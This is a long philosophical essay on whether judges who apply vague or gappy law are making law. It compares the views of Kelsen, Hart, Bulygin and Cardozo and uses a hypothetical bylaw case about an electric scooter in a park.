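# Whether applying indeterminate law is itself an act of lawmaking

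## Indeterminate law, and what applying or making law means

On the usual account, legislatures make the law and courts apply it. This account is hardest to defend when the law does not settle the case. A statute may contain a word that neither clearly covers the facts nor clearly excludes them, or there may be no rule on the matter, and the judge must still decide for one side. Legal philosophers disagree about what the judge is doing in such cases. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that every application of a norm creates a lower norm, so judges make law in easy cases too. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo held that judges legislate only in the gaps. Declaratory theorists hold that judges find law that already exists. Ronald Dworkin, who thought that the law has an answer even in hard cases, also denied that judges make it. Some of this disagreement is about what courts do, but some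 arises because these writers do not all mean the same thing by "law", "apply" and "make".

### General and individual norms

A norm is a rule or order that lays down what someone must, may or can validly do. A general norm, such as a statute, covers a class of people or cases, while an individual norm covers named parties in one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives examples of both. The UK Parliament created a general norm when it enacted that value added tax "shall be charged at the rate of 20 per cent". A magistrate who writes "fine: five shillings" on the court docket creates an individual norm, under which the defendant owes five shillings and the bailiff may collect only that sum. An individual norm can also be created without words. A police officer at the scene of an accident can give a driver a duty to stop by raising a hand, because the law authorises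 the officer to direct traffic.

Without authority of that kind, an order creates no duty to obey. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen contrasted a bandit who demands cash with a father who tells his child what to do. The bandit may get the money, but the victim has no duty to hand it over. The father's instruction binds the child because a further norm, which people already take for granted, empowers fathers to give instructions. Legal authority works the same way, usually with more steps. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen traced a death sentence to the criminal statute that the court applied, and the statute to the constitution that empowers the legislature. Delegated authority is a legal power to make decisions that bind others, conferred by a higher norm or by an authorised person. On Kelsen's theory, an individual norm issued by someone without that power is void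 and has no legal existence, as Burazin (2021) notes in *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms*.

### What a judgment does

A court's judgment can contain norms of both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates the result of a case, meaning who won, from the ruling on the disputed point of law. Suppose a trustee wrongfully gives trust property to someone who pays nothing and doesn't know of the wrong. The court orders the recipient to return it. That order is an individual norm, which concerns only her. But to reach it, the court had to rule that people in her position must return such property, and in England or the United States later courts may have to follow that ruling. Lawyers call this practice *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided") and a decision with this force a precedent.

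Precedent has limits that matter for the argument about lawmaking. Most judgments set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts. A later court can also distinguish a precedent by pointing to a new fact and ruling more narrowly. For example, if the next recipient has already pledged the property as security for a loan, a court may let her keep it. In some legal systems, judges are not allowed to justify a decision by citing an earlier one, which is at most good evidence of what the legislation requires.

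The result, by contrast, binds the parties everywhere, and once no further appeal is possible it stands whether it was right or wrong. Burazin explains that for Kelsen, even an order that departs from the statute becomes valid if the legal system contains the principle of *res judicata* (a matter finally decided). This leads easily to the idea that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, resisted that step with a comparison to games. Players without an official scorer apply the scoring rule themselves. Once a scorer is appointed whose rulings are final, the players' tallies no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer can still misapply it. A game in which the score was whatever the scorer chose would be a different game,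 which Hart called "scorer's discretion". So judges do not make the rules they apply merely because their rulings are final. But the comparison depends, as Hart acknowledged, on a scoring rule with a core of settled meaning. Where the rule gives no answer, the scorer cannot misapply it, and the comparison helps much less.

### When the law leaves a case open

Law is indeterminate when its sources leave more than one answer to a case legally open. Vague words are the most familiar cause. *Law and Language* considers a ban on careless driving under which driving on bald tyres counts as careless. A new tyre is not bald, and no tyre becomes bald by losing one molecule of rubber, yet tyres do go bald. For some partly worn tyres, the ban does not make clear how a judge should decide.

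Law can be indeterminate because a rule is missing, as well as because a rule is vague. A case for which existing law supplies no answer is called a gap. Hart wrote that before the English case of *Rex v. Taylor*, it might have seemed entirely open whether the Court of Criminal Appeal had authority to depart from its own precedents when a person's liberty was at stake. The court ruled that it did, and later courts have followed the ruling. Whether gaps exist is disputed, partly because legal systems have rules for deciding cases when other rules give no answer. Mark Greenberg's *Legal Interpretation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives burdens of proof as an example of these "closure rules".

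Rules and principles can also conflict. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), which *Law and Language* discusses, a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that they should have convicted, because the Act was meant partly to protect road surfaces. One legal principle required the judges to pursue Parliament's purpose, and another required them to punish only conduct that the statute unequivocally prohibited. No third principle ranked the two. But conflict does not always leave a case open. When two statutes contradict each other, lawyers presume that the later one overrides the earlier.

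The courts' disagreement in *Garner v Burr* does not show that the law was indeterminate. A better test, from *Law and Language*, is whether the legal materials that the judges had a duty to act on required either decision. If they required neither, the conviction was lawful, but an acquittal would have been too. If they required a conviction, the law was determinate but hard to work out, and the magistrates got it wrong. Difficulty varies with the reader. As Greenberg points out, an arcane tax question may be obvious to an experienced tax lawyer, and it would be odd if the law were more determinate for that lawyer than for anyone else.

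The test is hard to use because theorists disagree about which cases, if any, are indeterminate. Some philosophers hold that even "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so a vague rule always has one right answer. Dworkin reached a similar conclusion about law with a different argument. A theorist who calls a case indeterminate is therefore already rejecting these views.

### Open texture

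Hart says that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they leave some borderline cases unsettled. His example is a rule that no vehicle may be taken into the park. Whoever makes the rule has in mind things such as cars, buses and motorcycles, and has decided that peace and quiet are worth excluding them. But neither the word "vehicle" nor the lawmaker's aim settles whether the rule excludes an electric toy car. The toy has some features of the plain cases and lacks others, and nobody has yet weighed a little peace in the park against the pleasure of the children who use such toys. Hart attributes such gaps to two human handicaps: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they cannot have settled in advance what they want in each. Whoever has to resolve the doubt must make "something in the nature of a choice between open alternatives".

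Precedents have the same problem, but it is worse because a later judge must first work out which features of the earlier case mattered. Hart compared a father who tells his son to take off his hat in church with one who takes off his own and says "Look". The second boy has to wonder whether it matters which hand he uses. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the example of a case in which a manufacturer was liable to a person who became ill from drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposing snail. Lawyers could read the decision as applying to beverages, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure if its maker is careless.

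A legislature could make the rule less open by defining its terms, for instance by declaring that a vehicle is anything with wheels and a motor. Hart thought this often unwise, because it settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone has seen what is at stake in them. In this park, the definition would probably exclude an electric wheelchair. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, considers this argument about what rules ought to be like the main one. On Bix's reading, Hart was recommending a way of applying rules that gives judges some discretion to choose between answers the law leaves open. The term "open texture" came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the way any word might turn vague in extreme, imaginary circumstances. The chapter also gives some support to the linguistic reading, since Hart calls natural languages "irreducibly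 open-textured".

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged Hart with the example of a truck in perfect working order, set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from plain that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, stresses that Fuller was attacking the idea of clear cases and had little quarrel with the idea of doubtful ones. Fuller thought nobody could identify a clear case without asking what the rule is for. If he was right, every use of the rule involves a judgment about its purpose. Some cases may still be clear, because a rule's purpose can be as plain as its wording.

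### Applying a norm and observing it

People other than judges also have to read legal rules. Kelsen called a person who obeys or disobeys the law a "subject", and a person who applies it by executing its sanctions an "organ". If a rule requires judges to punish thieves, a shopper who steals nothing observes the rule, and a judge who sentences a thief applies it. Burazin shows that Kelsen later also counted plaintiffs and public prosecutors among those who apply the law. A narrower sense is more useful for the question of lawmaking, because a plaintiff can request an order but cannot issue one. In that sense, application is the use of a norm by someone empowered to decide a case under it. Observance is compliance with a norm by someone who is subject to it and has no such power.

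A person observing a rule and an official applying it may reason identically. Hart spoke of private individuals applying rules to themselves, and he regarded this as the normal way for law to work, since no legal system could supply an official for every occasion. A player who keeps count after a scorer is appointed still uses the same scoring rule as the scorer. The legal effect differs, because the player's tally is an opinion about the score, while the scorer's ruling fixes it. The same person can also do both at once. Judges usually have a duty to decide the cases that come before them, so a judge who applies the law of theft is also observing a norm about judges.

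### Three meanings of "making law"

In one sense, to make law is to create an individual norm that binds the parties to a case. The magistrate who imposes the five-shilling fine engages in this case-specific lawmaking, and so does a judge who sentences a murderer on overwhelming evidence under a clear statute. Anyone who accepts this usage must therefore say that courts routinely make law, whether or not the law they apply is indeterminate. Many people would rather say that the magistrate merely enforced existing law.

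General lawmaking creates or changes a norm that binds in later cases. Legislatures do it openly. Hart thought that English courts also do it when they narrow or widen the rule for which a precedent stands, and he compared this to an administrative body using its power to specify what counts as a "fair rate" in some industry. People who accuse judges of usurping the legislature's role are usually objecting to general lawmaking, and few would object on that ground to a fine that binds one defendant.

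The phrase is also used more loosely, for conduct that sets a pattern other people follow although it has no legal force. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describe legal systems that have no official doctrine of precedent but whose courts are often said to use earlier decisions much as English judges do. These courts may do so only because they expect experienced appellate judges to have been right. The sociologist of law Eugen Ehrlich went further and identified law with the rules people actually live by, whether or not courts would enforce them. Kelsen replied that every society has many such rules and that most of them are not law, so Ehrlich had defined society instead. Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* partly supports Kelsen, since it holds that habits and obedience, even combined with orders and threats, do not make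 a rule. Nobody has a legal duty to follow a pattern until it acquires legal force, which can happen if a court adopts it or if the legal order treats custom as a source of law.

### A scooter in the park

Suppose a town bylaw reads "No vehicles in the park". It doesn't define "vehicle", and no court has ruled on electric scooters. A scooter has a motor and carries a person fast enough to hurt somebody, but it is also quiet, light and not very different from Hart's toy car. Suppose also that lawyers who consulted everything relevant would find that the law leaves open whether scooters are banned. Dworkin would object to that last assumption, but without it defenders of the other positions would have no case to argue about.

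A rider reads the sign at the gate, concludes that her scooter is not a "vehicle" as the bylaw uses the word, and rides in. She is subject to the bylaw but has no power to decide anything under it. She has done this all summer, and others who saw her have started bringing their own scooters. A park warden thinks the scooter is a vehicle. The bylaw empowers wardens to order vehicles out and issue penalty notices, and this warden does both. The rider challenges the penalty in court. The judge must uphold or cancel it, and the ruling on what "vehicle" means will bind lower courts in later cases.

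All three had to choose a reading that the bylaw did not require. Which of them, if any, made law, and in which of the three senses?

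## Kelsen's thesis that every application of a norm creates a lower norm

Kelsen's theory implies that the warden and the judge in the scooter case made law and that the rider did not. It would imply the same if the bylaw had explicitly named electric scooters, because Kelsen holds that anyone who applies a norm creates another norm below it. An unclear bylaw only requires the official to supply more of the new norm's content.

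### The hierarchy of norms

Kelsen was arguing against a sharp division of labour between legislatures and courts. In *Los jueces ¿Crean derecho?* ("Do judges create law?"), the Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin (2003) traces this division to the Enlightenment, the French Revolution and Napoleon's codes. On that view, judges were to be mere technicians.

Kelsen took his alternative from his Viennese colleague Adolf Merkl. In a passage quoted on the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2015), Kelsen credited Merkl with having "relativized what had ossified into the absolute", meaning the opposition between general and individual norms. Legal theorists had overlooked the range of norms between a statute and a concrete legal act, and Kelsen admitted that he had too, in his 1911 treatise.

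The theory starts from a difference between law and morality. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen observed that people can deduce the rule against lying from a general norm of truthfulness. They cannot deduce a speed limit from a constitution, so someone with authority under another legal norm has to create it by an act of will. Law regulates its own creation, because some legal norms determine who may create others, by what procedure, and sometimes with what content. Kelsen called a norm "higher" than the norms whose creation it governs, and noted that this was a figure of speech.

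The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* illustrates the idea with a Californian statute. When some people meet in a hall, debate a document and raise their hands, their actions count as legislation because California's constitution gives them that meaning. California's constitution is valid because the US Constitution authorises it. No higher law authorises the US Constitution, so anyone who treats it as binding has to presuppose that people ought to follow it. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm. Accepting it is optional, and an anarchist who rejects it will see only people exercising power over one another.

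"Creation" and "application" thus become relative terms, since the same act can do both. A parliament that passes a statute creates law for the courts. It also applies the constitution, which sets out how statutes are made and may limit their content, for instance by forbidding statutes that restrict religious freedom. A judge who decides a case under the statute applies it and creates law for the parties. On this view, as Bulygin explains, legislatures and judges differ only in degree. The judge usually has less room, but both create law within limits set by a higher norm. In the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (1960), quoted in Pimenta's *A aplicação do direito no pensamento kelseniano*, Kelsen concluded that lawyers are wrong to sort legal acts into acts of creation and acts of application.

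Kelsen allowed two exceptions, one at each end of the chain. At the top, people merely presuppose the basic norm; they do not create it by applying a higher one. Bulygin puts this end point slightly lower, at the enactment of the first constitution, which he describes as pure creation because there was no enacted norm to apply. At the bottom, carrying out a sanction is pure application because it creates no further norm.

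### A theft sentence, step by step

Suppose a statute requires judges to punish theft with up to 24 months in prison. A judge finds that a man stole a bicycle and sentences him to eight months, and prison officers lock him up.

| Act | What those acting apply | What they create |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the theft statute | The constitution's rules on legislation | A general norm: judges are to punish thieves with up to 24 months in prison |
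| The judge sentences the man | The theft statute and the rules of criminal procedure | An individual norm: this man is to spend eight months in prison |
| Prison officers lock him up | The judge's order | No norm |

The middle row is the controversial one. Kelsen defends it on the ground that the order contains things the statute does not. The statute covers thieves in general and sets a maximum sentence, so the judge has to establish that this man is a thief and decide how long he will serve. Bustamante (2010), in *A criação do direito pela jurisprudência*, adds other matters that a criminal statute may leave to the court, such as whether the prison regime will be open or closed and what counts for or against the offender. The order also has an effect that the statute lacked. The man was a thief from the moment he took the bicycle, but nobody could lawfully make him serve eight months for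 it until a judge ordered it. Kelsen therefore held that judgments constitute a legal situation and do not merely declare one.

The bottom row covers only the physical act of locking a door. A prison governor who uses a power under the prison rules to order the man into a particular wing creates another individual norm, which an officer then carries out. So the chain can continue past the judge, and it ends with whoever acts without making a decision that binds someone else.

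### The frame

In his 1934 essay *On the theory of interpretation*, Kelsen argued that a higher norm never completely settles the decision that applies it. He described interpretation as an intellectual activity that accompanies each step from a higher norm to a lower one. In a passage quoted by Paulson (2019), in *The Neo-Kantian Dimension of Kelsen’s Legal Theory and its Limits*, he called the norm to be applied "simply a frame within which various possibilities for application are given". Any decision inside the frame conforms to the norm. The theft statute's frame contains every sentence up to 24 months, so a sentence of eight months conforms and one of thirty months does not.

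Lawmakers leave some indeterminacy in the law on purpose. In *Kelsenian Bases for the Interpretation of Law*, Ibarra Palafox and Hernández Manríquez (2026) explain that, on Kelsen's account, lawmakers do so because no statute could anticipate every event and because they expect courts to continue making the law more definite. A sentencing range is one example. Other indeterminacy is unintended and arises from ambiguous words, conflicting provisions, or text that differs from what the lawmaker evidently wanted.

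*Kelsen and legal interpretation* (2017) objects that Kelsen had no single concept of indeterminacy. Kelsen treated a sentencing range and a doubtful word together because in both cases the judge must issue one order, and the higher norm permits several without determining which. The two problems do look different. Everyone in court agrees that the theft statute allows both eight months and nine, but when the argument is about the word "vehicle", each side usually maintains that the law is already in its favour.

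When a norm permits several decisions, the judge has to choose one, and Kelsen called this choice an act of will. *Validity and correctness in Kelsen's theory of legal interpretation* (2017) describes the resulting view of interpretation as a hybrid of cognition and will. A judge can learn from studying a statute which sentences it allows, but not that one of them, say eight months, is the legally correct one. Kelsen said that officials choose among the permitted readings "for political reasons", meaning reasons that legal science cannot supply. He compared the search for the only correct judgment under a statute to a search for the only just statutes under a constitution. Few people expect to find the right rate of income tax in a constitution, and Kelsen thought it equally mistaken to look for the right sentence in a statute.

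Lawyers talk as if each norm had one correct reading. Kelsen considered this a fiction but thought it could be useful, because a litigant may accept defeat more easily if persuaded that no other decision was possible. He thought scholars would do more good by setting out every possible reading, including politically unwelcome ones. A legislature that saw how many meanings its statute could have might draft the next one better.

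### Why Kelsen called gaps a fiction

Kelsen accepted that a vague word can leave a judge with several answers, but he denied that a missing rule can leave a judge with none. A case that Bulygin takes from the legal theorist Fernando Atria illustrates the issue. A newly married couple in Scotland want to go on holiday together. The husband wants to go to France and the wife to South Africa, and one of them takes the dispute to court. Scots law, by assumption, has no rule about which spouse chooses.

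On Kelsen's view, the court can decide this case by applying existing law. The law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so neither spouse has a duty to follow the other, and the court dismisses the claim. In his earlier work, Kelsen based this on a norm that he thought every legal order contained, which leaves people free to do whatever they have no duty to avoid. He later gave up that norm and said that the court applies the legal order as a whole in dismissing the claim. Kelsen called the gap a fiction because he thought that people who still speak of one are objecting that the outcome is unjust. He added that a legal order can authorise its courts to uphold a claim that no general norm supports if they find the lack of such a norm unjust.

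Bulygin replies that "permitted" can mean either that no norm prohibits an action or that some norm allows it. In the first, weaker sense, Kelsen's principle means only that what the law does not prohibit is not prohibited, which is true but gives the judge no guidance. In the stronger sense, it means that every legal order contains a norm allowing everything the order does not forbid. Some legal orders do contain such a norm, at least in part. For example, the rule that there is no crime without a law closes the gaps in criminal law wherever it is in force. But a legal order could lack such a norm, and Bulygin thinks that a civil judge would then have no duty to dismiss. In his view, a conservative judge could lawfully let the husband choose, by analogy with a since-repealed Argentine rule that a wife had to live wherever her husband settled, and a feminist judge could lawfully let the wife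 choose.

Bulygin has the stronger argument, because whether a legal order settles every case depends on which norms it contains and cannot be deduced from the concept of law alone. But Kelsen's thesis that applying a norm creates a lower one still holds if gaps exist. The judge in the holiday case would still issue an individual norm, though higher law would determine less of its content.

### Authentic interpretation and other readings

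Kelsen reserved the term "authentic interpretation" for the interpretation that an organ gives to a norm when applying it. Such an interpretation creates law, even if it is careless or implausible, because the legal order empowers the person who gives it. Many other people interpret norms without creating any.

Legal scholars have no such power. A professor who concludes in a commentary that electric scooters are not vehicles has changed nobody's rights, even if every judge admires the book. Kelsen thought that scholars should not even draw such conclusions. In his view, their task is to list the meanings that a norm can bear, and a scholar who recommends one of them has moved from science into politics. According to a remark that Paulson cites, Merkl thought that legal science could offer only examples of the possible readings, never a complete list.

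People who only have to obey the law also interpret it, because they cannot comply with a norm without deciding what it requires of them. If the norm allows more than one reading, they must choose one, as a judge does. In the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen said that this choice is not authentic. It does not bind the organ that applies the norm, and the person who makes it risks the organ taking a different view and treating the conduct as an offence.

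The difference is legal power, which neither knowledge nor care can replace. A judge who rides a scooter to work through the park is in the same position as any other rider, even after studying the bylaw for years. Asking a lawyer or an AI agent to do the reasoning would not give a rider that power either.

Pimenta points out that Kelsen's notion of an organ includes private individuals whenever the legal order empowers them to create norms, as it does when they make contracts. If the rider had hired her scooter, she and the hire company would have applied contract law and created individual norms, such as her duty to return the scooter by six o'clock. She has no comparable power when she reads the sign at the park gate, because no norm provides that scooters are allowed if riders decide that they are.

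Kelsen also held that an organ can create a valid norm that is "altogether outside the frame". Suppose the judge in the theft case misreads the statute and orders thirty months. An appeal court can set the sentence aside, but if nobody appeals in time, the sentence stands, and its validity rests on the principle of *res judicata*. Unlike a scholar who lists an impossible reading, a court that adopts one can create valid law.

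### The verdict on the scooter

If the bylaw leaves open whether scooters are vehicles, both readings lie inside its frame. The warden chose one of them and had power under the bylaw to act on it. The warden created individual norms for the rider by ordering her out and issuing the penalty notice. The judge can cancel the penalty, but an order binds until a court cancels it.

The judge creates an individual norm whichever way the case goes. Upholding the penalty confirms that the rider must pay, and cancelling it establishes that she need not. The ruling on what "vehicle" means will also bind lower courts in later cases, so the judge makes general law as well as law for this case. Bustamante explains that, for Kelsen, a court can create general norms only if the legal order makes its precedents binding, in which case the order has given the court part of the work of legislation. In a country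 whose courts cannot set binding precedents, the same judgment would create a norm for this rider alone.

The rider observed the bylaw or broke it, depending on what the judge decides. She did not apply it in Kelsen's sense, and she created no norm, even though other people copied her. Kelsen thought ordinary people can create general norms through custom, even without meaning to, but only if the constitution, written or unwritten, treats custom as a source of law and the people concerned believe they are following a binding norm. People who bring scooters to the park for fun don't meet the second condition, because they don't think they have to bring them.

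### Bulygin's objection

Bulygin accepts that judges issue orders but doubts that they create law by doing so. He divides a judgment into the reasons, where the judge describes the facts and cites a general norm, and the operative part, where the judge orders somebody to do something. The order is justified if it follows logically from the reasons. In a 1966 essay that Bustamante quotes, Bulygin concluded that an authority creates a norm only if the norm's content is neither identical to that of an existing norm nor a logical consequence of existing norms. Judges have a duty to deduce their orders from general norms and the facts. An order deduced this way contains nothing new, so the judge has not created it in any interesting sense.

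The sentencing example is a problem for this test. The statute and the theft together imply that the judge may order any term up to 24 months, but not that the judge must order eight. The same is true of Bulygin's own example, in which the criminal code punishes homicide with between eight and 25 years and the judge fixes twelve. By the 1966 test, the judge in each case created at least the length of the sentence.

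In 2003 Bulygin conceded that the order results from an act of will and includes details missing from the general norm, but he still found it exaggerated to speak of creating law when the order rests on a norm that the legislature made. Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Bulygin uses "law" for general norms only, and he doubts that an instruction to one person should count as a norm. He would rather call it a "disposition" or a "command", and keeps "individual norm" only because Kelsen used it.

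Kelsen has a stronger reply for cases where the statute does fix the exact result. Suppose the bylaw sets a penalty of exactly £50 and the rider admits that she drove a car across the grass. Anyone can work out what the warden ought to do, but the £50 isn't collectable until somebody with the power to impose the penalty does so. *Lógica y normas positivas*, a reply to Bulygin, makes the general point that norms originate in acts of creation and not in logic. Logic can show what an order ought to contain, but there is no order until an official issues it, and the order changes what other people may do to the rider. This is enough for Kelsen's claim that even easy cases involve creation.

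Bustamante offers another defence, which works less well in easy cases. Bulygin had said that courts mostly produce definitions and only rarely norms. Bustamante answers that a court which defines a term changes the law, because the definition settles something the statute left unsettled. He borrows the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik's idea of a "transformation", which is a step from premises to a conclusion that does not follow from them, even if one adds a trivial and commonly known premise. A ruling that scooters are vehicles fits this definition well. But Bustamante claims that judges take such steps even in the easiest cases, and Peczenik's definition seems to exclude that, because the premise that a car is a vehicle is trivial and commonly known.

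Bulygin's own view, given in *Sodba in ustvarjanje prava* (2010), a Slovenian translation of the 1966 essay, is that judges sometimes create general norms and that their definitions contribute a good deal to the law. In the holiday case, a judge who dismisses the husband's claim does more than report that Scots law is silent. The decision permits the wife to go her own way, and to justify it the judge needs a general norm, such as that neither spouse has to follow the other's choice. By hypothesis Scots law contained no such norm, so the judge must have supplied it. Any judge who gives reasons is committed to treating similar cases alike, since it would be irrational not to. The new norm does not at first bind other judges, but if they follow it, it can become a settled part of the law.

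Kelsen came close to admitting this. He wrote that a court which upholds a claim without support in existing law applies a general norm that it considers just, but he insisted that this norm was not positive law, meaning law laid down by people. Bulygin finds this inconsistent, since the judge is a person and has just laid the norm down. Kelsen could answer that a norm in a judge's reasons has no legal force until something authorises it, such as a doctrine of precedent. This would explain why the norm does not yet bind anyone else, but Kelsen would be conceding that the judge needed a general norm and had to invent one. His account of individual norms survives Bulygin's objection, but it does not explain what is distinctive about the holiday case or the ruling on "vehicle".

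### Whether the thesis is trivial

A critic could accept all of this and still find the thesis nearly trivial. Kelsen classes the rider's conduct as observance and sets aside the bare execution of a sanction, so "application" mostly means using a power to issue norms, and anyone who uses that power issues norms. Pimenta makes a related complaint, that Kelsen's account covers only norms that confer powers and does not explain what method anyone should use to apply them.

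This criticism of the bare slogan is fair. The slogan is close to true by definition and covers the eight-month sentence and a landmark ruling equally well. But Kelsen drew conclusions from it that his opponents reject. He concluded that nothing in the law makes one decision inside the frame more correct than another, which anyone who believes in a single right answer has to deny. He also concluded that a person's power to change someone else's legal position depends on a higher norm, not on how well that person reasons. Many people find that hard to accept when the official has reasoned badly and a bystander has reasoned well.

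*The Making of Constitutional Democracy* raises the opposite worry, that theories like this one prove too much. If no institution can really apply a rule made by another, it is unclear what a parliament achieves by passing one. But Kelsen kept the distinction between creating and applying law, though he made it relative. In the theft case, it was still parliament that decided no thief should spend more than 24 months in prison, and the judge who decided that this one should spend eight. This defence works only while judges stay within parliament's limits.

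### Whether the thesis leaves judges unconstrained

Paulson thinks that Kelsen's theory cannot keep officials within the frame of a norm's possible readings. Officially, scholars list those readings and officials choose from the list. But once Kelsen admits that an official can create a valid norm that is not on the list, the list constrains nobody. Paulson concludes that it may serve as an ideal. He suggests reading Kelsen as offering both an official theory, in which legal science limits what can count as valid law, and a fallback close to legal realism, in which the law is whatever officials in fact lay down. Ibarra Palafox and Hernández Manríquez defend a more restrictive reading, in which judges have discretion but may select only from the meanings that the higher norm contains. Their reading fits what Kelsen wrote about the frame, but it is hard to reconcile with his admission that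 valid norms can fall outside it.

The best reply on Kelsen's behalf is that a judgment's validity is a separate question from its conformity to the statute. The frame determines whether a judgment conforms, and this matters to most judges because an appeal court can set aside a thirty-month sentence for exceeding the statutory maximum. Only a decision that can no longer be appealed is safe from correction. For disputes to end, a legal system has to let some decisions stand even if they are wrong, and Kelsen was describing what follows from that.

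This reply works better for trial judges than for a supreme court. For Kelsen, a norm is a legal norm only if it attaches a sanction to the conduct it is meant to prevent. If supreme court judges face no sanction for going outside the frame, then on his theory they have no legal duty to stay within it. He can still say their judgment departs from the statute, but the judgment is valid law.

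## The view that judges legislate only in the gaps

In Kelsen's thesis, a £50 penalty under a clear bylaw and a ruling that scooters are vehicles belong to the same class, because both create norms. Many lawyers would say instead that a judge who upholds the penalty applies existing law, and that judges make law only where existing law does not settle the case.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave this view its best-known wording in *Southern Pacific v. Jensen* (1917). A workman had died on board a ship at a pier in New York City. According to *Note and Comment*, a law-review report on the decision, the terms of New York's Workmen's Compensation Act clearly covered the case. The Court nevertheless held that his widow and children could not receive an award under the Act, because the accident had happened on navigable waters. In his dissent, which Cardozo (1921)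 quotes in *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, Holmes wrote that judges "must and do legislate, but they do so only interstitially", meaning in the small spaces between existing rules. A judge could not, for example, refuse to enforce the doctrine of consideration because he thought it was historical nonsense. Under that doctrine, the common law enforces most promises only if the other side gives something in return.

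Cardozo developed Holmes's remark into a full account in a series of lectures at Yale, while he was a judge on New York's highest court. He took it for granted that judges made law, without arguing that they should, and tried to work out what he was doing when he decided a case.

### Where existing law runs out

In Cardozo's account, a judge looks first to the constitution and the statutes, and has a duty to obey any rule there that fits the case. If there is none, the judge turns to precedents, and one that plainly fits usually ends the search. Cardozo compared this routine work to matching a colour against samples spread out on a desk, and remarked that if judges did nothing else, the one with the best card index would be the wisest. When no precedent fits, there is a gap in the law. The judge then has to make law for the two litigants and, since later courts will follow the ruling, for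 other people as well.

Statutes also have gaps. Cardozo quoted the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who thought interpretation becomes difficult mainly when the legislature "has had no meaning at all" on a point because the question never occurred to it. Cardozo thought ordinary English and American statutes leave narrower gaps than the common law, because they go into detail. Constitutions leave wide gaps, because they mostly state general principles.

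Most cases do not fall into a gap. Cardozo thought that a majority of the appeals before his court had only one reasonable outcome. In many others the rule was certain and the judges had to decide only how it applied to the facts, for instance whether something had blocked a traveller's view of an approaching train. He called the remaining share "not large" but not negligible. Patterson (1939), in *Cardozo's Philosophy of Law*, puts Cardozo's estimate at about ten per cent. Patterson suspected that the true figure was higher, unless Cardozo was counting only decisions that overruled a precedent or announced a novel doctrine. Either figure covers only appeals, and Cardozo observed that most people obey legal rules all their lives without ever asking a court what they mean.

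### The four methods

Cardozo described four methods by which judges extend or restrict existing rules. The method of logic, which he called the method of philosophy, applies the principle behind earlier decisions to new cases, by deduction or analogy. He gave this method a presumption in its favour because people expect courts to treat like cases alike. For example, someone who lost a case as a defendant expects to win on the same point as a plaintiff.

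Unchecked logic can produce odd results. Suppose a house burns down after the owner has agreed to sell it but before title has passed. Courts of equity treat as done what ought to be done, so they regarded the buyer as the owner as soon as the sale was agreed, and the buyer bore the loss. If the sale had been of a piano, the seller would have borne it. Cardozo thought that neither policy nor justice required the difference, and noted that critics had attacked the rule about houses. Patterson records that New York changed that rule by statute in 1936, on the initiative of a law revision commission that Cardozo had inspired.

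The method of history applies where legal concepts make sense only in light of their past. Land law is the main example, since no one drafting a code from scratch would have invented feudal tenures. Patterson adds a practical reason for leaving such rules alone. Title insurers would find it harder to guarantee who owns land if judges were free to adjust the rules of conveyancing to their own sense of justice.

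Cardozo thought that custom now creates few new rules but does much to determine how existing ones apply. For example, an employer must protect workers with the care that prudent people commonly take, and a court can learn what that care is only from how people behave. He also thought that commercial practice could still create new kinds of negotiable instrument, documents such as cheques that transfer a right to payment.

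The fourth method, which Cardozo called sociology, is based on social welfare. It applies when a social need outweighs consistency, history and custom, and judges also use it to choose between those methods when they conflict. Cardozo used it to explain *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a court refused to let a murderer benefit from his victim's will. Another example was the old rule against contracts in restraint of trade, which judges had relaxed as business conditions changed.

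Welfare is a vague standard, and Gray thought that a judge with nothing else to go on should follow his own notions of right and wrong. Cardozo disagreed. He thought that a judge who believed going to the theatre was a sin should not let that belief settle an open point of law against the community's standards. But he thought judges could refuse to endorse a common practice and hold people to standards that the community professed but had lazily stopped observing.

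### What judges share with legislators, and what they do not

A judge filling a gap in the law, like a legislator, cannot look up how to weigh certainty against fairness. Cardozo thought that both had to learn this from experience, study and reflection, or "from life itself". He admired Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, which instructs a judge who finds no applicable statute or custom to adopt the rule that he would make as a legislator. Cardozo wrote that the resulting law "is not found, but made".

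The judge, however, has much less room. Precedent, professional tradition and the example of colleagues narrow the choice, even inside a gap. Judges also cannot lay down detailed regulations. Patterson illustrates this with the kind of scheme at issue in *Jensen*. A court unhappy with the rule that employers are liable only if they were at fault could not replace it with a fixed schedule of compensation. No legal reasoning shows that an injured worker should receive exactly half of his wages for a set period, whereas a legislature can simply choose the figure.

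Cardozo's example of judges who went too far was the French court at Château-Thierry, whose members became known as "the good judges". Between 1889 and 1904, under their president, Magnaud, they seem to have asked in every case what a good man would wish to do, and they sometimes ruled contrary to the statute. Cardozo did not claim firsthand knowledge of their work, but he was sure American judges should not imitate it.

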